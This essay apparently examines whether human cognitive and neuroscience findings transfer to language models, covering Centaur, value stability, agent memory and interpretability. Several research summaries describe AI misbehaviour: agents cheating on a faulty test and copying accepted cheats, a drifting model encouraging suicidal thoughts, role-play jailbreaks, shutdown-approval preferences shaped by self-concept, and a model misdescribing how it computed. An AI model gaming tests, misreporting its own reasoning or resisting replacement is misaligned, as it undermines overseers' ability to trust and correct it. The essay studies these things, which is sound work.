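Most of these scores measure how well Centaur predicts a person's next choice when given that person's earlier choices. A very poor model of a person can score well on this. Suppose someone plays 100 rounds on two slot machines and switches machines once. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if the rule played the game on its own, it would never switch.

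In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) therefore let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back into the prompt. In one game, the first machine paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds reversed after 50 rounds. People usually switch within several rounds of such a reversal. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine long after the reversal. Ordinary Llama was worse at predicting choices in this game, but it switched more like the learning model that had generated those choices. Centaur also made many more errors than people on a card-sorting test outside its training data, in which the sorting rule changes without warning.

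The two teams disagree about a third game, the horizon task. After four rounds in which the experimenter dictates the choice, the player gets either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, because they will have time to use what they learn. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play this game by itself, it earned about as much as people (54.1 points on average against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova's team found that Centaur did not adjust its choices to the number remaining the way people do. Binz's team compared overall earnings and an estimated exploration parameter, while Namazova's followed the choices round by round. A player could earn the human average without adjusting to the number of rounds left, so the different measures may explain some of the disagreement.

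The tests in which a model plays by itself matter more for alignment. An AI agent halfway through a long task is reading a record of its own earlier actions. That record has no human choices to keep the agent's behavior close to a person's, so small differences can accumulate.

### Taking away the instructions

Other critics removed information from the prompt to find out what Centaur was using. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur did best. In separate tests, they deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the participant's past choices, and replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. With the instructions deleted or replaced, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the past choices, it did so on two. Xie and Zhu (2025),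 in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in the sequence of choices.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Centaur's failure to follow the order to output J is weak evidence for this, because training rewarded it only for predicting people who had read instructions, not for obeying them. If the record shows someone pressing both keys, that person is not following the order, and a good predictor should expect both keys again. A careful reader could also work out some of the deleted instructions from the record, which in one task lists how leafy each tree was, which garden it was for, which key the person pressed and how many points that earned.

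The result from the version with only past choices is harder to dismiss. But Centaur predicted people's choices best with the intact text on all four tasks, so it was using more than the sequence of past choices. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute made this point to Live Science in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, though he thought the critics had done enough to shift the burden of proof.

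A larger study suggests that the shortcut is real on some tasks but does not explain most of the performance. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from 27 experiments for eight of them. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − score with changed text) / (ln k − score with full text)

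Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score from guessing. With two options, guessing scores 0.69. A model that scores 0.44 with the full text and 0.48 without the instructions has R = 0.21/0.25, or about 0.84.

That happens to be the average R that Oh and Gobet found when they removed the instructions. When they also replaced the descriptions of what people saw and the results they received with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", R fell to −0.12. When they left only the past choices, R was −0.26. Xie and Zhu's shortcut worked on the two tasks they had examined but failed on average across the 27.

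These figures probably overstate how much the models depend on the missing details. A model that had merely lost useful information should fall to the level of guessing, where R is 0. Scores below 0 suggest that the strange prompts also misled the models.

In one test, Oh and Gobet used a task related to temptation, in which people choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Each offer depended on the person's last answer, so the order of the offers carried information. Shuffling the earlier offers changed the models' predictions, as it should have. In a different task, where order carried no information, shuffling made almost no difference. The models had learned how both experiments worked, but a model could predict exactly when people will take the smaller sum without being tempted by it.

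### Failures that people share and failures they don't

Marr treated shared errors as evidence of a shared algorithm. This evidence is weaker for Centaur, because its developers trained it on millions of human choices, including mistakes. It can reproduce a familiar human error without having whatever causes the error in people. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and argues that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not humans produced it.

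Testing human limits that the training data doesn't directly cover is more informative. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers told Science, in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. He also got it to give response times of 1 millisecond. The digit result is good evidence of a different mechanism, because the digits stay in Centaur's context, where attention can read them back, whereas a person has to hold them in mind. So when Centaur correctly predicts that a participant will forget something, it cannot be because its own memory fills up as a person's does.

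In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and his co-authors add that even a model that passed such tests might predict behaviour without explaining it. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one but works differently. The comparison is fair, but such a model could still be useful to someone who only needs predictions.

Ordinary chatbots raise a further problem, because their training data may describe the experiment. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the evidence on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In a standard test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the participant has to say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-4 did about as well as people on published tests of this kind, but its training data probably included them. Michal Kosinski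 therefore used 40 new stories, and GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds, which it couldn't have done just by remembering the exact wording.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the stories so that the right answer changed too. In one version the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn and shouldn't be misled by the label. GPT-3.5 often answered as though the person couldn't see inside. It may have been repeating the answer to a famous test, but a later study found another reason for many of the errors. The models often failed to infer that people can see through a transparent bag, and did better when the story said so. These are old models, and current ones may well pass. Any similar test still needs to check that the model has understood the changed detail, because otherwise a mistake about what the person can see could be taken for an inability to reason about beliefs.

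### What Centaur's authors have found since

Live Science asked the researchers who built Centaur about Liu and Ding's criticisms and had received no response when it published its story. Some of those researchers have since helped assemble a larger collection, Psych-201, with about 26 million responses from 208,000 people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Psych-201 tasks Centaur had never trained on, it predicted people better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This supports their claim that Centaur generalises, but it doesn't address the criticism that Centaur behaves differently when it plays by itself.

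Their main finding is that post-trained models, the kind people actually use, predict human choices less well than the pretrained models they are built from. This was true in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. These effects are small, but they are growing. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the drop rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the pretrained models kept getting better at predicting people.

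Some of the loss may be an improvement, because people make predictable mistakes in reasoning and developers train assistants not to make them. An assistant that solves a puzzle most participants get wrong matches the participants less well, but it hasn't necessarily become less kind. The study also covers only models with public weights. Even so, anyone applying human findings to an assistant should be wary of evidence from its pretrained version.

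Telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details hardly improved its predictions of that person's choices. A model can therefore write convincingly as a 35-year-old nurse, as the persona selection model would suggest, without those details helping it much to predict what a particular 35-year-old nurse will do.

### Three causes of one behaviour

An experiment on cognitive dissonance shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of a human-like result. According to the standard theory, people feel uncomfortable when they freely do something that conflicts with their attitudes, and they change those attitudes to reduce the discomfort. In a 2025 study in PNAS, Steven Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin. Its opinion of Putin then moved towards the position it had argued. It moved further when the prompt gave GPT-4o an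 apparent choice of which essay to write, and choice has a similar effect on people.

GPT-4o may have a counterpart to the human mechanism, a process that detects conflicts between the model's actions and attitudes and works to remove them.

GPT-4o might instead have learned a summary of how people behave. Its training text presumably includes decades of writing about dissonance and many ordinary conversations in which people defend a side they chose. The model could reproduce the effect of choice because writers who choose a position usually believe it.

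Alternatively, the model might praise Putin in its next answer simply because more praise is a likelier continuation after several paragraphs of it. This would be a different way to produce the answer, with no conflict to remove. It easily explains the shift in opinion, but it needs some addition to explain why choice matters.

New experiments could help separate these explanations. Researchers could replace the model's essay with an equally one-sided essay labeled as a stranger's work. They could also invent a variation on the dissonance experiment, run it on people first, and keep the results private until they had tested the model. This variation would be most useful if people did something that neither psychologists nor the public expected.

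| Cause of the shift | The essay is a stranger's | People behave unexpectedly in an unpublished variation |
|---|---|---|
| A counterpart to the human mechanism | Shift mostly disappears | Model behaves as people did |
| A learned summary of human behaviour | Shift mostly disappears | Model behaves as people were expected to |
| The essay colours later text | Shift remains | Any match is a coincidence |

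The stranger's essay can count against the third explanation, but it can't distinguish between the first two. Testing the model on a published effect that later turned out to be false would help distinguish them. If the model shows the effect and real people don't, the model probably learned it from reports.

A learned summary still has some value as a reply to the disanalogy objection, because a summary that reliably guides a model's actions might count as performing M's function. But human findings would then apply to the model only as far as the summary is accurate. If the summary were good enough to pass every new test, it would also be hard to distinguish from the human mechanism by behaviour alone, so researchers would have to look inside the model.

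### An addition done two ways

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked inside a Claude model to find out how it added two numbers. They found that it used two parallel paths, one that estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit exactly, and combined the results to get the right answer. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

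A model could add 47 + 38 using two paths. If one path puts the total from 80 to 89 and the other finds that it ends in 5, the answer must be 85. A child who carries the 1 also gets 85, so you can't tell the method from the correct answer.

The mistakes could show which method is being used. A child who forgets to carry the 1 gets 75, and makes this kind of mistake only when the units add up to 10 or more. A system that combines an estimate with a last digit could also get 75 if its estimate were too low, or 95 if it were too high. It could also be off by 10 on 42 + 37, where there is nothing to carry. Someone who believed the model's explanation would therefore predict the wrong mistakes.

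The model's explanation is what we would expect from a learned summary, because people who write about addition describe carrying the 1. Its calculation was a different solution to the same task. Two of the three causes can therefore occur in one conversation, and the model's explanation of its behaviour is poor evidence of which one produced it. An explanation from GPT-4o that it changed its mind about Putin because it felt inconsistent would be poor evidence for the same reason.

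Even two language models trained on nearly the same task can reach similar answers by different steps. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to the words people used to complete sentences. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and a similar model, Pythia, correlated at 0.92. But when the researchers converted each layer's activity into word predictions, likely words rose gradually in those predictions through Pythia's layers and jumped sharply at the end of GPT-2. Some of this difference may come from how the two models store words, which affects the conversion. The result is still a reason not to infer a shared process from matching answers, especially between a model and a person.

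### When is a match good enough?

A match between a model's behavior and people's can be useful without a shared cause if the new situation is close to those in which researchers have already checked the match. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped build Centaur, used the model in place of human participants to develop theories of how people choose between two products. In each of 25 rounds, AI agents designed experiments to distinguish between two rival theories, collected Centaur's choices, and rewrote the theory that fitted those choices less well.

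The researchers then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people, scoring each theory by the average squared gap between the predicted and actual share of people who chose a product. The better theory scored 0.021, while the two standard theories that the search had started from scored 0.110 and 0.161. These scores correspond to typical gaps of about 14, 33 and 40 percentage points. Theories developed with human participants scored 0.018, but they had the advantage of being based on those ten experiments.

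Jagadish and colleagues argue that Centaur only had to imitate people well enough to show which of two theories was closer to the truth. They recommend returning to human participants when the theories make similar predictions or the experiments differ more from Centaur's training data. Their product task was similar to that data. It also avoided Centaur's known weaknesses, because no choice affected the next and the task gave no feedback on whether answers were right.

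Oh and Gobet's results show that how well a model predicts people's behavior can depend heavily on how similar the experiment is to its training data. On familiar experiments, all fourteen of their models predicted behavior better than the best model that wasn't trained on human choices, but only three did so on new experiments.

A developer can therefore rely on behaviour to find out whether an assistant gives in to flattery in ordinary customer service. Studies of people suggest which kinds of flattery to try, and the developer can test these on the assistant in thousands of realistic conversations. If the assistant responds as people do, the developer can predict how it will respond in similar conversations without knowing what causes the response.

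That forecast is much less reliable if the assistant later controls a company's money and can act without anyone noticing. The possible causes then lead to different predictions. An assistant with something like human loyalty might stay loyal, while one with a summary of how people write in customer service might have nothing that applies to this situation. One that learned to please users because doing so earned high scores might stop once pleasing them no longer helped.

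Strong optimisation makes the problem worse because it tends to find the cases where a match fails. Suppose a developer uses simulated people to score 10,000 business plans by how much real people would approve of them. The simulation is accurate for all but ten plans, which it greatly overrates. A plan picked at random has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of the ten, but the plan with the highest score is very likely to be one of them. Reinforcement learning also searches for high scores. Even if human-like conduct earned the highest score in all but a few situations, training could find those few and reward the model for acting differently in them.

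## Can values be stable without lasting memory or a single life?

An assistant will stay loyal in new circumstances only if something keeps its values stable. In people, memory and the continuity of a single life seem to provide much of that stability, and a language model usually has neither. A critic can therefore extend the disanalogy objection by arguing that even if a model picked up a human-like motive from text, findings about how people keep their values might not help us predict whether the model would keep it.

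### What carries over between conversations

A language model brings the same fixed weights to every conversation, but loses its context when the conversation ends. Many agents also have an external memory store, a file or database where software saves notes and from which it copies relevant ones into the context later. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write this arrangement as:

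y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

In this formula, x is the new task, M(x) is what the software retrieves from the store for that task, and the square brackets join the two into one text. The model π_θ has weights θ and produces the output y. When such an agent learns from experience, only M changes. Without M, the model starts every conversation in the same state, which is why *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes language models as inherently stateless.

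One set of weights can also serve thousands of conversations at once. A provider loads copies onto many machines, and each conversation runs as a separate instance with its own context. The instances share the character that came from training, but not what happens in their conversations. If a user spends an afternoon persuading one instance that its employer is corrupt, the others have no record of it.

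### What steadies a person

According to *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a person's ranking of values generally changes slowly, over years, though the values active in a particular judgement depend on context. Psychologists have several explanations for why the ranking changes slowly. One is habit, as when someone returns a lost wallet because they have always done so. The brain also consolidates memories gradually, so one bad afternoon changes little after decades of experience. People tell themselves a story about their lives, and someone who remembers giving up a good job on principle has a reason to keep acting that way. They also have reputations to protect because others remember what they did, and spouses and business partners hold them to their commitments.

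Habit plausibly has a counterpart in a model's weights. The rest depend on a record that lasts from one occasion to the next or on repeated contact with the same people, and an ordinary chatbot has neither.

### Patients who forgot their lives

If people needed to remember their lives to keep their character, amnesia should disrupt their character. Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002), in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, tested D.B., a 78-year-old man with brain damage from a cardiac arrest. They read him 24 words, such as "lonely" and "river", and asked him to recall a specific event from his life for each. Two healthy people of about his age recalled an event for every word. D.B. could not recall any, and he could not retain new memories.

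D.B. then rated how well 60 trait words described him, and did so again a week later. His two sets of ratings correlated at 0.69, close to the healthy pair's 0.74. They also matched his daughter's ratings of him (0.64) about as well as the healthy parents' ratings matched their children's (0.62). His ratings correlated at only 0.30 with the ratings that the other participants' children gave their own parents, so he was not just choosing flattering words. However, his ratings of his daughter correlated at only 0.23 with her ratings of herself, against 0.61 for the healthy parents, so the knowledge he had kept was specifically about himself.

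Other patients show a similar pattern. W.J., the student in Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom's *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (1996), temporarily forgot her first term at college after a blow to the head, but she described what she had been like there in the same way before and after her memories returned. K.C. could not recall anything he had ever done, but he agreed with his mother on 73% of the traits on a list. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) describes an exception, S.G., who lost memories of his past and was also less certain of his traits.

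These studies are small, and they measured what patients believed about themselves, which can differ from how they act when tempted. *Who Are You?* reports that seven people with severe amnesia for new events rated their own personalities consistently over a year, but their ratings differed from their caregivers'. The gap shrank when the caregivers described the patients as they had been before their injuries, which suggests that the patients had changed without updating their picture of themselves. Brain damage can change a personality. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, K.C. was a thrill-seeking extrovert before his accident and became quiet and reserved afterward.

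People can keep a stable sense of their own character without remembering the events that formed it, though they may need new memories to update it. Fixed weights could play a similar role in a model, which does not need a record of any particular training example to keep behaving as the examples taught it. But a model that describes its values from its weights may also have an outdated view of itself, and so be wrong about how it behaves 100,000 words into a conversation.

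These patients formed their characters over decades of ordinary life, while their memories still worked. Their cases are good evidence about keeping values, but they do not show that a system that never had such a life could acquire the same values.

### The same question in a different task

Models' values look steady when researchers only reword the question. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models' descriptions of their own values shifted moderately with the wording, but their decisions in situations involving those values were highly stable. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), all ten models typically made the same choice when researchers repeated a clinical case.

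*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' preferences stay stable when the task changes. The study collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, asking the same questions on their own and as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of the models' preferences stayed the same, but the details changed much more than they did when questions were reworded. For example, the number of lives in one region that a model treated as equal to one life in another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5, so a model that treated ten lives as equal to one in an essay might treat 25 as equal to one in a video script.

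This resembles how people keep a stable ranking of values while their judgements vary with context, although nobody gave people the same test to compare the size of the shifts. The models' answers may also have been predictions of what a Reddit user or a video presenter would think. In either case, a safety test in one setting gives developers limited assurance about another.

### Drift within a conversation

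A model's character can also slip as a conversation goes on. *The Assistant Axis* reports simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with three open models, in which researchers tracked how close each model's internal activity stayed to its usual Assistant character. The models stayed close to it when helping with coding and writing, but moved away when users disclosed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. One model eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

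Drift in these models seems to work differently from a human mood or grievance, which can build up over an evening. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A reply's position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written, which fits the earlier finding that emotion vectors do not persist as a mood does. A conversation can still push the model steadily in one direction, because each message responds to the last.

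The researchers also found a way to limit drift that nobody could use on a person. At several layers, they changed the activity h by this rule:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activity's position along it, and τ is the lowest position the rule allows. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 3. If the position is 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 1, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v, which raises the position to 3. The rule reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used role-play to get around safety training, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

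Coding is less protective in longer sessions. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took real sessions with coding agents, some thousands of turns long, and asked models unrelated personal questions at various points. In a fresh chat, a model might answer that it has no favourite programming language. After hours of debugging, it might choose Python and explain why. In one session tested on 23 models, 17 moved away from their usual manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with the same models after filler text of equal length. Drift often appeared at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily, and one short reminder reversed it in nearly all the models tested with it. However, naming a favourite language is a change of manner, and is little evidence of whether the model would now treat its user worse.

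Beliefs and choices can shift too. In Geng, Chen and colleagues' *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 changed 55% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 25% of its stated positions but 40% of the actions it chose, so judging by its statements alone would have underestimated the change in its behaviour. People also change their minds in debates, but they keep the new opinion afterwards, whereas a model without a memory store returns to its old one in the next conversation.

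### Thousands of instances and one character

Nobody has lived thousands of lives at once with the same character, so human research offers no direct guide to the consequences, but some can be calculated. If a manipulative argument works on a model in 1% of fresh conversations, someone who tries it on 100 instances has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A person would probably become suspicious after a few attempts, but each instance encounters the argument for the first time.

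Copies of a model are also poor checks on one another because they share blind spots. If ten employees check a payment and each independently misses a fraud one time in ten, all ten will miss it only once in 10 billion cases. With ten copies of a model that each have the same miss rate, all ten could miss it as often as one time in ten in the worst case.

It is not even clear which of these things a model's concern for itself would be about. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained versions of five open models on short dialogues that stated what "I" referred to and expressed no preferences. Some versions learned that they were their weights, and others that they were a single running process. The researchers then proposed shutting the model down and giving its work to a replacement:

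| What the model learned that it was | Approved if the replacement was identical | Approved if the replacement was unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| This running process | 11% | 5% |

The questions were hypothetical and multiple-choice, and none of the models could act on its answer. Still, 1,200 short dialogues about identity were enough to change which events each version treated as a loss. For people, having a body mostly determines which events count as a loss, so we can't use findings about human self-preservation to infer what a model would try to preserve.

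### Cheating that spreads

Instances can influence one another when developers put them in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone.

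In teams, the agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a cheating submission that the system had marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid likens this to research on social norms, in which people break a rule more readily after seeing others break it with approval.

The labels support that comparison up to a point. Adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But agents also copied rejected cheats. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Besides signaling approval, the file showed agents how to pass a test that every honest program had failed. Likewise, a person who copies a colleague's tax dodge may have been held back less by a lack of permission than by not having thought of it.

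In another experiment, Vaid placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours and no code was labelled "accepted". Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating also depended heavily on which of two problems the agents were solving. On one problem, it rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

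The weights never changed in any of these experiments, so the same character produced both the honest and the dishonest behaviour. The effect was also much weaker outside the original conversation. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The effect is not inevitable either, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

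### Would memory make a model steadier?

A memory store might supply what chatbots lack. *From Storage to Experience* argues that agents lose track of their larger objective because they choose whatever looks sensible at each step, and that a lasting, explicit record of the goal makes this less likely.

An accident with an always-on assistant called Paul supports the argument. Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and in February 2026 it began to refer to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to software that sent the description of Paul only at the start of a session. In a reconstruction of this setup, the agent ignored its user, failed to recognise how the user was contacting it, or stopped speaking as Paul in 37 of 40 sessions, although the whole conversation was still in its context. None of these failures occurred in 20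 sessions in which the software sent the description every time. Without the description, a friendly conversation with a person could keep the agent speaking as Paul for a while, but one automated check was enough to make it stop.

The agent then usually called itself Claude, so it fell back on the character in its weights. The experiment tested only one persona and one model, and keeping a name is not the same as keeping values. Still, it suggests that a record of past behaviour does less to keep an agent stable than a fixed statement of who it is.

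Memories that an agent writes for itself have mostly had the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues let agents built on seven models save notes from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful requests. All seven became less safe. On a set of web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful requests without notes and 50% with them, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 17% to 23%. In a related test, replacing the notes with instructions of the same length raised GPT-4o's rate only from 37% to 38%, so the content of the notes was responsible. Notes from successful work describe how to complete tasks and rarely record a decision to stop. Adding notes about refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse some harmless requests.

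Stored preferences can also affect tasks where they are irrelevant. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored facts such as a user's impatience or dislike of spending money, and these affected settings in such tasks for all eight models. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeated summarising can distort stored memories. "Usually takes the train for short trips" could become "prefers trains" and eventually "refuses to fly".

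On current evidence, persistent memory makes models easier to change when they write it themselves, and more stable when it holds commitments that their experience cannot alter. Developers could let an agent write its own memories but keep its commitments in a section it can read and not edit. People have no such protected section, and their consolidated habits are only a rough equivalent.

Some findings about human stability could therefore apply to AI assistants. The amnesia cases give reason to expect that a trained character can survive without a life story, and research on persuasion and social norms suggests which pressures to test it with. But findings that depend on reputation, or on remembering a promise, should not apply to an assistant that forgets each conversation. They might apply to an agent that works with the same colleagues for years and keeps a record of what it promised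 them. If thousands of instances shared that record, one instance's mistake could spread to all the others. Vaid leaves open whether an act of cheating recorded in shared memory would cause lasting harm.

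## If networks can be fully inspected, what is left to learn from brains?

A developer who wants to know why an AI agent cheated can restore its context from just before the event, delete one sentence and run the model again, then repeat this a thousand times with a different change each time. Nobody can do that with a person. This gives critics an objection to neuro-inspired alignment that applies even if models have human mechanisms. If researchers can open, copy, rerun and edit the system they care about, studying brains, which they can barely observe, seems needlessly indirect.

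Researchers who predict a model's loyalty from studies of friendship still have to look for M or a substitute in the model, so a critic can reasonably ask why they don't start by inspecting the model.

### How much of a brain can researchers see?

Most recordings of healthy human brains come from fMRI, which produces a single number for all the neurons in a voxel, often 3 mm wide. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* gives an average of 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of human cortex, so a voxel of that size (27 cubic millimetres) contains about 1.1 million neurons. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* uses a lower density, about 16,000 per cubic millimetre, which would make it about 430,000.

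Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, traces fMRI's limits to the brain's own circuitry, so a sharper scanner would help less than one might expect. Blood flow can rise when excitation and inhibition increase together, even if the cells send out no more signals than before. In some recordings, the blood response was just as strong even though the neurons had stopped firing entirely. The signal is also very sensitive to neuromodulators, which affect motivation and attention. An area's signal may therefore rise because a person cares about the task, which doesn't show what the area contributes to it.

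In laboratory animals, researchers can record individual neurons. The 2022 review *Multiregion neuronal activity* describes a microscope technique that might record up to a million neurons at once, or about 1 in 70 of the roughly 70 million in a mouse brain (*Whole-brain Optical Imaging*). However, it would record each neuron only about twice a second, and neurons can fire many times in that period. In freely moving mice, Cherkkil, Viavattine and colleagues (*CortexCAM*, 2026) imaged more than 9,000 neurons at once. Hoffmann, Henninger and colleagues (*Blazed oblique plane microscopy reveals scale-invariant inference of brain-wide population activity*, 2023) recorded across the whole brain of an adult vertebrate in enough detail to see single cells, but most vertebrate brains are too large and opaque for this.

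Wiring is easier to map than activity, because biologists can slice a dead brain and photograph it with an electron microscope. A complete map of neurons and their connections is called a connectome. *Good neighbors, bad neighbors* recounts that biologists produced the first in the 1980s, for the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published one for an adult fruit fly's brain, which has more than 100,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, roughly 1/400 of a mouse brain, along with activity it had recorded from many of the same cells while the mouse was alive. In living people, researchers can only use MRI to map about 1,000 areas and the bundles of fibres between them.

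Anyone with a language model's weights already has its connectome, and ordinary software can record every activation for every token.

| | Living human brain | Laboratory animal's brain | Language model, with its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Usually averages over many thousands of neurons | Single neurons, at best about a million at once in mice | Every unit |
| Wiring | Large bundles of fibres | Whole brain in worms and flies, a small sample in mice | Every weight |
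| Repeating the same moment exactly | Impossible | Impossible | Routine |
| Changing one chosen unit | Not practical | Possible for some cells | Possible for any unit |

Being able to repeat a run exactly saves a lot of work. Suppose a measurement of brain activity varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 10, and an experimenter is looking for a change of 1. Averaging n trials leaves an error of about 10/√n, so reducing the error to 0.5 takes 400 trials. With a network, one run before an intervention and one after it give the exact difference for that prompt. (Rounding can vary slightly when many processors share the work, but engineers can prevent this.) Researchers don't need to repeat a prompt to average out noise, but they still need many prompts because any single one may be unusual.

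Only people with a network's weights have this access. Outside researchers can inspect Llama or Qwen models, but not Claude. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that we don't know whether techniques that work on open models also work on laboratories' unpublished designs, but expects at least some to transfer.

### Donkey Kong transistors

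The objection from access also assumes that seeing everything leads to understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this on a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors connect. The resulting simulation could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the games as three behaviours and studied the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

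Neuroscientists learn what a brain area does partly by seeing what an animal or patient can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording first applied this lesion method to the chip, disabling each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checking whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 stopped none. But 186 transistors were each necessary for exactly one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about chips might have wrongly concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

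There are no such transistors. The chip's parts do simple jobs such as adding two digits, and every game uses them. If only Donkey Kong happened to add two numbers during start-up that require carrying a 1, a broken carrying circuit would stop Donkey Kong and leave the other games running, even though the circuit does general arithmetic and isn't specific to that game.

The other methods also found patterns that would look important in a brain:

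| Method | What it found | Why this was misleading or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Tuning curves, which plot a unit's activity against something outside it | Transistors that responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples shown had no direct role in setting brightness |
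| Averaging activity over small regions | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | They were by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | Some real influences between parts of the chip | It missed other real influences |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that followed the chip's clock and its signal to read or write memory | They did not explain how the chip processes information |

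The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding two stored numbers) and moves on to the next. An electrical engineering student could explain this cycle, but none of these methods recovered it, even though Jonas and Kording had complete data.

They meant this as a warning to neuroscientists who hope that bigger recordings will explain the brain. The warning applies equally to anyone who thinks access to a network's weights makes other evidence unnecessary, because a developer is in the same position with a language model as they were with the chip.

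### Why the methods work better on networks

The chip may be too pessimistic a comparison. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* notes that the same methods have had successes in brains. Some neurons respond to one famous person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, and surgeons can evoke vivid experiences with small electric currents. The essay argues that the methods reveal less about chips because engineers design computers in separate layers. Transistor designers did not need to consider video games, so a transistor's activity reveals little about the game. Brains and neural networks instead change gradually, and in a network each adjustment depends on how the whole system performed. Their parts therefore come to track things that matter to the system's behaviour.

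This is the author's guess, but it fits results such as the emotion vectors in Claude, which researchers found and tested with the equivalents of neural recording and electrical stimulation.

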